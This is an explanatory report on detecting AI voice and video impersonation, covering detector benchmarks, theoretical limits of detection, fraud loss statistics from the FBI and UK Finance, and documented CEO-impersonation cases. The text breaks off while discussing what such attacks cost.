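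On a benchmark with 11 voice-cloning systems released between 2023 and 2025, ARCAS caught 99.84% of the fakes and passed 99.94% of the genuine recordings. Fontana and colleagues' hypothesis would predict near-random performance unless Neural Defend had trained ARCAS on all 11 systems. But when the benchmark's creators played the fakes through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, ARCAS caught only 57.6%.

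On the social media recordings in ML-ITW, ARCAS had an EER of 11.05%, much better than the 27.65% of the best published research detector but far worse than its own 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. It missed about a fifth of the ML-ITW fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the genuine recordings. Selvarajan and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to later changes to the recordings, such as compression by a social network or added background sound. For the best speech detectors, these changes now seem to matter more than whether the generator is new. Selvarajan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

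### Retraining and the delay it leaves

Detectors usually improve once they have examples of new fakes, so developers can keep retraining them. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data together. Training only on the new fakes takes less computation, but a network can then lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Face-D²CL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one existing method's AUC on face swaps fell from 0.74 to 0.34 after it learned to detect wholly synthetic faces.

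Continual learning is a group of methods for updating a network without this loss. Some mix a small store of old samples into each update. Others discourage changes to the parts of the network that matter most for old fakes, by training it to minimise

error on new fakes + λ × change in parameters important for old fakes

A larger λ protects old knowledge but makes it harder to learn anything new.

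These updates need very little computing. Fontana and colleagues report that fully retraining one of their networks took about 52 hours on a single graphics card and gave an AUC of 0.871 across the six collections. With continual learning, all the updates over the 80 simulated months took about 18 minutes, and the final AUC was 0.852. Large speech detectors take more computing to train, but Wang and colleagues describe methods that adjust only small added components and leave most of the foundation model unchanged.

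An update may not need many new fakes either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a face detector on one large collection, then updated it with only 25 fake videos from each of three others. Its final accuracy averaged 96.7% across the four. On three collections it had never trained on, its average AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.665 to 0.797 for five other methods. Two of those three collections date from 2020 or earlier, so this was not a true forward test. On the newest, DF40, the AUC was 0.846. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 92.14% accuracy in *Generalization-Preserved Learning* with another method that stores no old data.

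Hong and colleagues say that new kinds of speech generator appear every month, while retraining takes months or years, though they give no figures for either. If the computing takes hours or days, most of the delay must come from other work. The developer has to learn that a generator exists, collect and label its output, and check that the updated detector doesn't flag genuine customers more often.

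Suppose a company releases an updated detector every six months and stops collecting training data two months before each release. A generator that appears just before collection stops is covered after two months, and one that appears just after is covered after eight. If generators appear at a steady rate, the average wait is five months. Until then, customers depend on how well the detector works on a generator it was not trained on. An attacker's private generator might never enter the training data.

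## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

A detector can only use differences between fake and genuine recordings. If a generator produced every possible recording exactly as often as real speakers do, a fake would contain no evidence of its origin, and retraining the detector would not help. Theorists study how much detectors must weaken as generators approach that point, and whether longer recordings can make up for smaller differences.

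### The total variation bound

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of recordings differ. It is 0 if each recording has the same probability under both sources, and 1 if no recording could come from both. It equals 1 minus the overlap, which we find by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible recording.

Suppose a detector can observe only the length of a pause.

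| Pause | Genuine speech | Fake speech | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The overlap is 70%, so TV is 0.3. The best rule calls short pauses fake and long ones genuine, guesses when the pause is medium, and is wrong 35% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that when fake and genuine samples are equally common, no detector can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2.

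Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit on AUC. At any threshold, the share of fakes caught can exceed the share of genuine samples flagged by at most TV. Averaging this limit over every possible false alarm rate gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.5, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. When TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

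| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes a detector can catch while flagging 1% of genuine samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

Even the best possible detector may fall short of this ceiling. In the pause example, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.755 for AUC, but the best possible detector reaches only 0.695.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but their proof holds for any two sources, so it also covers speech and video. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the proof to images. For impersonation, the two sources could be a particular person and a model trained to imitate that person.

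Their evidence that TV is shrinking comes from language models, so it does not carry over to speech and faces. TV is hard to estimate even for text, and the evidence for speech and faces is indirect. For example, Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion models match real footage more closely than GANs did.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that when the total variation distance (TV) reaches 0, the most accurate strategy is to give every sample the more common label. If 5% of calls were fake, labelling every call genuine would be 95% accurate, and no detector could be more accurate.

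The "unwinnable" in their title also depends on the assumption that generators will keep improving until they reach this point. Their experiments do not show this happening. They trained a generator on each of 19 collections of small images and tried to detect its output. The strongest detector was almost perfectly accurate on most of the collections.

### Longer and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample. Their example is a social media account that may belong to a bot. A single post may reveal almost nothing, but an account has many posts, and weak evidence from each adds up. With independent samples, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed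 to reach a given AUC grows roughly in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

Halving the TV of a single sample therefore means collecting about four times as many.

A ten-minute call contains 200 three-second clips. Suppose the total variation distance between genuine and fake clips is 0.1, and an ideal detector's scores for both follow bell curves of the same width. The table shows how well the detector could do, depending on how much new evidence each clip adds.

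| Evidence | TV | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-second clip | 0.10 | 0.57 | 45% |
| Ten-minute call, worth 20 independent clips | 0.43 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Ten-minute call, worth 200 independent clips | 0.92 | 0.99 | 4% |

Clips from one call are not independent, since they share a speaker, a telephone line and perhaps a generator. If the generator's only flaw is a slightly wrong average pitch, ten minutes of speech lets the detector measure that pitch more precisely but gives it no other flaws to find. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, assuming a particular pattern of dependence, and find that detection is still possible but needs more samples. Schnell points out that more material can never make the best detector worse, but may not reduce its error to zero.

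A long call may contain flaws that no short clip could reveal, such as an accent that drifts. To be undetectable in a ten-minute call, a generator would have to match the way real people speak throughout.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their argument on real text detectors. Giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumption, a second independent sample would raise it only to about 0.81, so something other than the extra passage probably contributed.

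Longer recordings help existing speech detectors only up to a point. Nine detectors tested in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) did notably worse on recordings of two seconds or less. The detector in *RawTFNet* (2025) had an EER above 10% on recordings under two seconds and about 5% on those of two to four seconds, the length it was trained on. Its EER was slightly higher on recordings of four to eight seconds. To use a whole call, an operator would have to score many segments and combine the results.

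Comparisons between short and long clips can also mislead. *MOZAIC* (2026) tested AI models on fake video with sound. On one task, the models seemed to do 5 to 8 percentage points better with six-second clips than with three-second ones, but the gain disappeared when the researchers removed clips from an especially difficult generator that appeared only in the shorter set.

Longer samples help a detector least when it has to decide quickly. A voicemail may last only a few seconds, and on a longer call the fraudster is already persuading the victim while the detector gathers evidence.

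### Pixels as repeated samples

Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, had earlier applied similar reasoning to images, treating each pixel as a separate sample. They set up detection as a hypothesis test, a choice between two explanations of the same data. Either the pixels come from genuine images or they come from a GAN. Let d be the smallest TV per pixel that a GAN of a given design can achieve, and n the number of pixels. The best test then has

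error ≤ (1 − d²)^(n/2)

This formula gives an upper limit on an ideal detector's error, whereas the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues gives an upper limit on any detector's performance. If d is 0.01 and the image has a million pixels, the ideal detector's error is below 1 in 10²¹. With 10,000 pixels, the limit is 61%, which guarantees nothing because random guessing has a lower error.

The guarantee for large images is far too optimistic because Agarwal and Varshney assumed, to simplify the problem, that pixels are independent. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a million pixels contain far fewer than a million separate pieces of evidence. The guarantee also disappears if a generator matches genuine images exactly, since d is then 0.

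Aczel and colleagues found some evidence that higher resolution helps detectors. Their detectors became more accurate as medical images grew from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels. But they kept the generator's design almost unchanged, and its output became less realistic at larger sizes, which also made detection easier.

### Why current detectors fail before the limit

These formulas describe an ideal detector that knows how often each source produces every possible recording. A real detector learns from a limited collection of recordings, so the formulas don't predict its error rate in use, and it can fail badly even when TV is close to 1.

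Test results can show that a detector has not reached the limit. The false acceptance and false rejection rates of any detector must add up to at least 1 − TV. In the SpeechFake experiment, a detector trained on similar fakes had an EER of 3.54%, so TV was at least 0.93. The same design trained on 2019 data had an EER of 23.78%, so at least 20 percentage points of its error came from its training rather than a theoretical limit.

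A low error rate on a benchmark does not prove that fakes will be easy to detect elsewhere. Total variation (TV) includes every difference between two collections, even accidental ones such as the pause lengths in the 2021 ASVspoof data. Schnell adds that neither human nor AI writing has a single fixed distribution, and the same is true of speech. A detector for general use must separate many kinds of genuine speech from the output of many generators, and it may do well on most pairings of the two but fail on those that are most alike.

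### Synthetic traces in genuine speech

The two sources can also become more alike because genuine speech changes. Neural codecs can leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a voice generator, so Wang and colleagues concluded after ASVspoof 5 that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake.

*How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) tested this with codecs that can both compress real speech and produce the sound for a voice generator. Two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 had EERs of 8% to 9% on that contest's test, but 31% to 33% on fakes from six newer voice generators. Passing the genuine recordings through codecs as well raised the EERs to between 41% and 45%.

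They then trained detectors on the new material and varied the label given to genuine speech that had passed through a codec. The table shows one detector's EERs when the codec was Mimi, which the voice generator CSM also uses.

| Label for genuine speech passed through Mimi | Genuine speech passed through various codecs, against all fakes | Unprocessed genuine speech, against CSM's fakes |
|---|---|---|
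| Not used in training | 22.06% | 7.50% |
| Genuine | 11.29% | 14.25% |
| Fake | 26.97% | 6.17% |

Labelling this speech as genuine protected real callers but made CSM's fakes harder to catch, while labelling it as fake did the opposite. With two other codecs, the genuine label helped real callers without making the matching generator's fakes harder to catch. That label seems the better choice for a telephone service, where most calls are real.

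*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) reports larger failures. Existing detectors had an average EER of 28.67% on recordings compressed with neural codecs. Detectors trained with codec-processed real speech as examples of fakes did worst. The EER of one of them rose from 1.01% to 51.2% when a collection of recordings was compressed. Abdullah and colleagues trained a new detector to represent a recording in nearly the same way before and after compression, and its average EER was 12.77%.

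Older technology can cause similar errors. According to *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), detectors consistently gave high fake scores to genuine recordings that ordinary telephone and internet codecs had heavily compressed. *AUDDT* (2025) warns that noise reduction in conference calls can also make real speech look fake to a detector.

In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) propose that detectors judge separately whether speech came from a person and whether software has processed it. They used a program that makes a voice breathier or creakier without changing the speaker or words. After training on examples, their detector gave these results on 2,000 recordings of each type.

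| Recording | Judged genuine in origin | Judged fake in origin |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, unprocessed | 1,894 | 106 |
| Genuine, processed | 1,317 | 683 |
| Fake, unprocessed | 38 | 1,962 |
| Fake, processed | 229 | 1,771 |

The detector could tell almost perfectly whether software had processed a recording, but it misclassified 34% of processed genuine recordings as fake, compared with 5% of unprocessed ones. It also accepted 11% of processed fakes as genuine, compared with 2% of unprocessed ones. Training on one kind of processing did not transfer to another. A version with only two labels, "genuine" and "fake", accepted 12% of genuine recordings after a different program had restored their sound quality. Adding restored speech to its training raised that share to 88%.

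### A synthetic voice and a false identity

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not perfectly detect impersonation, because some people use synthetic voices to speak for themselves. King traces the term "voice cloning" to work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak.

| | Human voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Caller is the person claimed | Ordinary customer | Customer who speaks through a clone of their own voice |
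| Caller is someone else | Human impressionist | Fraudster using a clone |

A perfect detector of synthesis would flag a customer who speaks through a cloned voice and pass a human impressionist. Speaker verification alone would not solve the problem, because a good clone matches the customer's voice.

Schnell similarly distinguishes between deciding whether a student essay resembles AI writing and establishing that a particular student wrote it, which needs evidence such as drafts or an oral examination. An examiner can base each question on the last answer, whereas a detector has to work with a finished text. Likewise, someone who receives a suspicious call can ask questions or call back on a known number.

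The total variation (TV) bound applies only to the evidence a detector has. If a clone matched a customer's voice perfectly, TV would be 0 for the sound alone but could be close to 1 for the sound together with the result of a callback. But a callback can fail if the fraudster controls the customer's phone.

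## What do fraud records show?

Unlike benchmarks, which test only detectors, fraud records reflect every obstacle a fraudster meets. Official loss records also go back further than any detection contest, to a time when synthetic voices fooled almost no one.

### Reported losses since 2005

The longest series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints about online crime, mostly from people in the United States. The losses for 2005 and 2009 come from IC3 (2010), and the rest come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

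| Year | Reported losses | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $183 million | |
| 2009 | $560 million | 32% |
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | 12% |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 31% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

In 2005 and 2009, IC3 counted losses only in the complaints it referred to the police, so the table overstates the growth since then. The later rows are easier to compare. From 2015 to 2025, the number of complaints rose 3.5-fold, to just over a million, and the average loss rose more than fivefold, to $20,699.

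The timing of the losses gives little sign that voice cloning caused a jump. Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic, when much of ordinary life moved online. Since Microsoft announced the voice-cloning system VALL-E in January 2023, losses have grown by 21% to 33% a year, much as they did between 2015 and 2020. But the total also includes ransomware, stolen data and undelivered goods, so impersonation could have risen without it showing in the total.

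### Business email compromise and impostor scams

Business email compromise is more relevant to AI impersonation. The fraudster takes over or imitates an email account, phone number or video meeting and persuades a business to send money to the wrong account. If cloned voices of executives were making fraud much easier, losses from business email compromise should have risen quickly.

They rose quickly before cloning was cheap. The FBI's earlier annual reports put them at about $250 million in 2015, $1.8 billion in 2019 and $2.7 billion in 2022. The latest report gives these figures:

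| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses grew about sevenfold in the four years to 2019 and by about 11% in the three years to 2025. The average loss has fallen slightly. Better fakes may still have helped some fraudsters. Without them, losses might have fallen as companies tightened their payment rules.

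Reported losses from other kinds of impersonation have grown much faster. Losses to people posing as US government officials roughly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, and losses to fake technical support rose from $1.46 billion to $2.13 billion.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses a broader category, impostor scams, which covers people pretending to be officials, companies, relatives, romantic partners or technical support. Reported losses in its annual summaries were about $1.2 billion in 2020, $2.3 billion in 2021 and $2.95 billion in 2024. The steepest rise again came before the current generation of voice cloning. The FTC's database includes complaints from other agencies, including IC3, so adding its totals to the FBI's would count some losses twice.

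### The first AI category

For 2025, IC3 labelled complaints as AI-related for the first time. It counted 22,364 of them, about 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. These figures can't show a trend because no earlier year has the label.

The FBI's AI label means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 attaches this descriptor to a complaint in addition to a crime type, for tracking only. Its analysts review complaints and add such details where they think it appropriate. The definition does not require anyone to examine a recording or establish which software the fraudster used.

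Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-labelled losses, and has little to do with fake phone calls from a boss or a relative.

| Crime type | Reported losses | AI-labelled losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and other fraud based on trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
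| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crime types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

According to the FBI, investment fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once. They also make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to recommend an investment. Those videos impersonate specific real people, but the FBI doesn't separate the losses they caused from losses due to AI-written messages.

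The last four crime types in the table depend most on impersonating someone the victim knows or would obey. Together they account for about $76 million of AI-labelled losses, or 1.1% of all losses of those types. The FBI attributes just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. That is a small sum given that this kind of cloning has probably received the most publicity, but the victims are private individuals and many may never report it.

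The average loss was about $224,000 in the 135 AI-labelled complaints of business email compromise, compared with $123,000 in all complaints of that type. A convincing voice might persuade people to send more, or fraudsters might put more effort into large targets. With only 135 complaints, a few very large thefts could also account for the difference.

The published crime types for AI-labelled complaints account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the $893 million. The list for all complaints also falls short by about a quarter, so IC3 evidently leaves many complaints out of its listed types.

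### Why $893 million may be too low or too high

The AI label excludes victims who never suspected a fake or never complained. The FBI contrasts the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. For these reasons, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a security trade press article, treats the $893 million as a minimum.

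The figure is a lower bound only for losses in which AI played some part, and perhaps not even for those, because it may include losses in which the criminals used no AI. A victim may blame AI for a voice that belonged to a human impostor. Someone who lost money to a bogus investment in an AI company, or to a fake trading program advertised as using AI, could also mention AI in a complaint, and the definition would cover that complaint.

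The label also covers the whole loss, even though the fraud might have succeeded without AI. Criminals ran romance and investment scams for years without it. If a scammer uses a chatbot to polish messages that would have worked anyway, AI adds nothing to the loss, though it may save the scammer time.

We can write the losses that would not have happened without AI as

extra losses = L × r × c / d

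where L is the $893 million, r is the share of it in which the fraudster really used AI, c is the share of AI-assisted losses that would not have happened otherwise, and d is the share of AI-assisted losses that carry the label. Suppose that r is 0.6 and c is 0.3. If the label caught every case, so that d was 1, the extra losses would be about $161 million. If it caught only a fifth, they would be about $804 million. With r at 0.9, c at 0.8 and d still at a fifth, they would be $3.2 billion.

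All of these inputs are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. Depending on which inputs are used, the same official figure is compatible with AI causing less than 1% or about 15% of reported losses. A larger figure for 2026 wouldn't establish AI's share either, because d will rise as more victims learn to suspect AI.

### Cryptocurrency, scam compounds and reporting

Several changes besides AI have raised reported losses. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses. These losses rose by about $2 billion from 2024, nearly half of the overall increase. AI-labelled losses were $893 million in 2025, which could explain only about a fifth of the increase even if there had been none in 2024.

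Between 74% and 83% of AI-labelled losses also involve cryptocurrency. This is a range because the FBI puts losses involving both at $659 million in one table and $742 million in another, without explaining the difference. The remaining AI-labelled losses come to between $152 million and $235 million, or about 1% of all reported losses.

This overlap does not show whether cryptocurrency or AI mattered more. A scam may depend on both, because AI helps with the conversation that leads to the payment and cryptocurrency lets the criminal receive money from abroad in a form that a bank can't easily recall.

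The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, with $7.2 billion in losses, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. These organisations were holding many long conversations at once before chatbots could. AI may now be replacing some of that labour or making it more productive, but loss figures don't show whether a captive worker or a model wrote the messages.

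Changes in reporting can affect complaint counts as much as changes in crime do. Phishing complaints to IC3 from people aged 60 or over rose nearly 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by about a third. A change in criminals' behaviour would not easily explain both trends. Older people may have become more likely to report suspicious messages or state their age, or IC3 may have classified their complaints differently.

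Police work also affects whether victims know they are being defrauded. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not known it was fraud. Such a programme can prevent some losses and cause others to be recorded.

### Falling impersonation losses in Britain

British banks count fraud directly and use the same categories each year, so their records allow a different kind of comparison. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, covers payments that criminals tricked customers into making. In four of its eight categories, the customer means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but a criminal diverts the money.

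| Year | Fake bank or police | Other fake organisations | Fake chief executive | Fake invoice or changed bank details | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £90.9m | £55.8m | £4.8m | £68.8m | £220.3m |
| 2021 | £137.3m | £77.5m | £12.7m | £56.7m | £284.2m |
| 2022 | £109.8m | £67.8m | £13.4m | £49.5m | £240.5m |
| 2023 | £78.9m | £57.3m | £11.6m | £50.3m | £198.1m |
| 2024 | £67.9m | £37.2m | £11.9m | £43.1m | £160.1m |
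| 2025 | £55.5m | £36.9m | £5.6m | £41.3m | £139.3m |

Losses in these categories have halved since 2021, while voice cloning became cheap and easy. The number of cases in which people paid someone posing as their bank or the police fell even more, from 29,406 to 6,016. UK Finance's foreword describes losses to chief executive fraud as a record low, but its table shows a lower figure for 2020. The number of such cases, 197, is the lowest on record.

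UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and warnings shown to customers during payment. It also mentions confirmation of payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, so a customer who thinks they are paying a solicitor learns if the account belongs to someone else. The check works equally well whether the instruction came by email, from a human caller or from a cloned voice.

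Automated voice checks may also have helped. Telephone banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into a customer's account by phone and moves the money, fell from £29.6 million in 2016 to £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest figure on record. UK Finance says voice biometric software, which includes speaker verification, remains effective, but also says fewer people now bank by phone. It doesn't publish call numbers, so we can't tell whether the risk per call has fallen. Still, the total fell by more than half in 2025 alone, so successful spoofing doesn't appear to have been common enough to raise it.

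None of this has reduced fraud overall. In the other four categories (purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams), the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but that person turns out to be a criminal. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, bringing the total for all eight categories to £576 million, almost the same as in 2021.

Confirmation of payee does little against an investment scam, since the name on the account is the name the victim expects. UK Finance adds that victims who believe in the investment tend to ignore warnings, and that the first payments are often too small to look unusual. Criminals may therefore have moved to investment scams from types that banks had learned to stop. AI may be helping them, since most AI-labelled losses in the United States come from investment fraud. A deepfake of a celebrity recommending shares would appear in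 the British figures as investment fraud, not impersonation.

UK Finance also counts only frauds that caused a loss, so the figures don't show whether criminals are trying less often or failing more often. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection and co-wrote one of the report's forewords, says scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. If that is right, either the banks are stopping a growing share of impersonation attempts or most of the new attempts are other kinds of scam.

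The decline may be ending. Lloyds (2026), one of the largest British banks, reports that impersonation cases among its customers fell by only 3% in the year to June 2026, while the average loss rose by 10%, to £3,516, so total losses must have risen by about 7%. Cases involving a fake bank or police officer were 18% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. One bank's quarterly figures can vary for many reasons, and the number of bank and police impersonation cases in Britain would have to rise nearly fivefold to return to its 2021 level.

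Losses to fake officials doubled in the United States, while British losses to fake banks and police fell by 18%, even though criminals in both countries can use the same voice generators. The two series do not measure quite the same thing, since the British figures leave out payments in cash or gift cards and the American ones depend on victims filing a complaint. But differences in payment systems, bank rules and public awareness seem to matter at least as much as the quality of the fakes.

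### Counts from companies that sell detectors

Official records contain almost nothing about failed attempts, but the companies that screen calls and identity checks see many of them. Pindrop, which sells voice detectors to call centres, announced in 2025 that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 1,300% during 2024, from an average of one a month to seven a day.

These two descriptions do not match. A rise of 1,300% is a 14-fold increase, while going from one attack a month to seven a day is an increase of about 210-fold. The two may refer to different groups of customers or different periods, but a reader can't tell from either how many attacks there were.

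A detection company's count of attacks also grows when the company gains customers or improves its detector. Because fakes are rare among calls, most of the attacks it reports may be false alarms if it counts alarms without investigating them.

Companies that sell detectors also gain from alarming figures. Their counts provide some evidence that fraudsters now regularly use synthetic voices against call centres, which the official records neither confirm nor rule out. But the counts are weak evidence of growth unless the company publishes how many calls it screened, how it confirmed each fake and whether it changed its detector.

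### Frauds that succeeded

Individual cases can show when someone noticed the fraud, which totals cannot. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller wanted an urgent payment of €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary, and the victim sent it. The insurer Euler Hermes, which covered the loss, described the case to *The Wall Street Journal* without naming the firm.

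The caller rang again to say the parent company had repaid the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the victim had noticed that no repayment had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he did not pay again. Calling the chief executive back on his usual number would probably have prevented the first payment too. The public evidence that the caller used AI is thin, although people often cite this as the first known theft with a cloned voice. The victim recognised his superior's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and the insurer concluded that the criminals had used commercial software, but both could also have happened if the caller was a good impressionist.

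The engineering company Arup lost far more in early 2024, HK$200 million (about $25 million). An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call in which the financial officer and several colleagues appeared to be present. He then sent the money in 15 transfers. The Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake, and they believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings.

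The employee discovered the fraud when he contacted head office. Doing so before the first transfer would have stopped it, as would a rule requiring someone outside the call to approve a series of large payments to new accounts. If the police were right about the footage, an unexpected question might also have exposed the fraud. A video detector would have been less dependable, because openly available ones did little better than guessing on fakes collected from the internet that year.

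Arup's loss was more than three times the total that UK Finance recorded for chief executive fraud in 2025. Although Arup is a British company, its loss is not in the British figures for any year because the money left from Hong Kong. When a few very large thefts make up much of the total, a fall in one country's losses over a year or two may be partly luck.

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports the indictment, and Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) summarises the announcement in more detail. The prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2026 the men and their associates imitated the voices or images of chief executives and of lawyers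 at major firms, and persuaded employees to wire money. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom. All three are awaiting extradition and are presumed innocent.

The announcement does not name the software. It uses "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI of all kinds, so the phrase does not indicate how advanced the tools were.

Impersonating a lawyer as well as an executive could weaken an ordinary safeguard. An employee who doubts the chief executive's request may feel reassured when a well-known law firm seems to confirm it. Calling back helps only if the employee finds the number independently of the people on the call. The reports do not describe how the victims discovered the thefts.

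If the allegations are true, this one scheme took an average of at least $43 million a year. IC3 recorded only $30 million in AI-labelled losses to business email compromise in 2025. The comparison suggests that the AI-labelled figures leave out much of this kind of fraud, although the thefts may have been concentrated in other years and some victims may be foreign companies that never complained to IC3.

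Thefts on this scale don't require a synthetic voice. In April 2026 an Ohio jury convicted the last three of 25 defendants in a scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims. *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2026) describes it as an email hacking scheme.

### Frauds that failed

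In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and then a call from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone, according to Bloomberg. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

In the same year, an employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received calls, texts and a voicemail that imitated the chief executive's voice. The company said on its website that the employee ignored them and told the security team. The sender had used WhatsApp, which the company didn't normally use for business, and had pressed for urgent action, so the employee didn't have to decide whether the voice was real.

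No detector was reported to have played a part in any of these cases. That is weaker evidence against detectors than it seems, because newspapers have nothing to report when a detector blocks a call, and companies prefer to publicise attempts that an alert employee defeated. The cases do show that people can stop a convincing fake without a detector, and that the successful frauds went through when no one outside the conversation had to confirm the payment.

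### Stopping the money afterwards

A payment control can work even after the victim has believed the impostor. Since 2018, an IC3 team has asked banks to freeze money that victims have just sent to criminals. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of it.

That success rate does not apply to fraud in general, because the team acts mainly when a victim reports a bank transfer quickly. The frozen money equals only about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year, and it has not necessarily been returned to victims.

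One FBI example shows how a control can protect victims before they notice a fraud. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, and sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The IC3 team had the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account after a similar deception. The receiving bank already knew about the account and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

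This control relied on recognising an account number that an earlier victim had reported, so no one had to recognise a fake. But criminals can open new accounts.

Recovery varies with the type of victim. In Britain, customers who paid a fake bank or police officer got back 80% of their losses in 2025, whereas victims of chief executive fraud, mostly businesses, got back only 20%. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most victims of these scams. The rules cover only individuals, charities and very small firms, and only payments of up to £85,000. Larger companies usually have to rely on stopping a payment to an impostor before it leaves.

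## What does an impersonation attack cost, and when does it pay?

Fraud records show what victims lost, but not what the fraudsters spent. Evidence on spending comes from researchers and journalists who kept their bills, from one well-documented political stunt, and from advertisements on criminal marketplaces. The bills are the most reliable evidence. Advertisements show only asking prices, and some are for products the seller doesn't have.

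| Year | Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One face-swap video | $552 and two weeks' work | Journalist's spending |
| 2023 | One minute of deepfake video | $300 to $20,000 | Criminals' advertisements |
| 2024 | One recording in a president's voice | $1 | Its maker's account |
| 2024 | One automated scam call | $0.39 | Researchers' bills |
| 2024 | One successful automated scam | under $0.75 | Researchers' bills, successes only |
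| 2025 | Fake video or voice message | from $50 or $30 | Criminals' advertisements |

### Prices since 2019

The 2019 figure comes from Lee's *I created my own deepfake* (2019). Lee put a *Star Trek* character's face on Mark Zuckerberg in a video of his testimony to Congress. The Daily Dot (2019) called the process laborious and the result less than perfect. By 2023, a deepfake cost a few dollars and took eight minutes to make, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*. The two videos differed too much for their prices to give a reliable rate of decline, but the saving in time is hard to dismiss.

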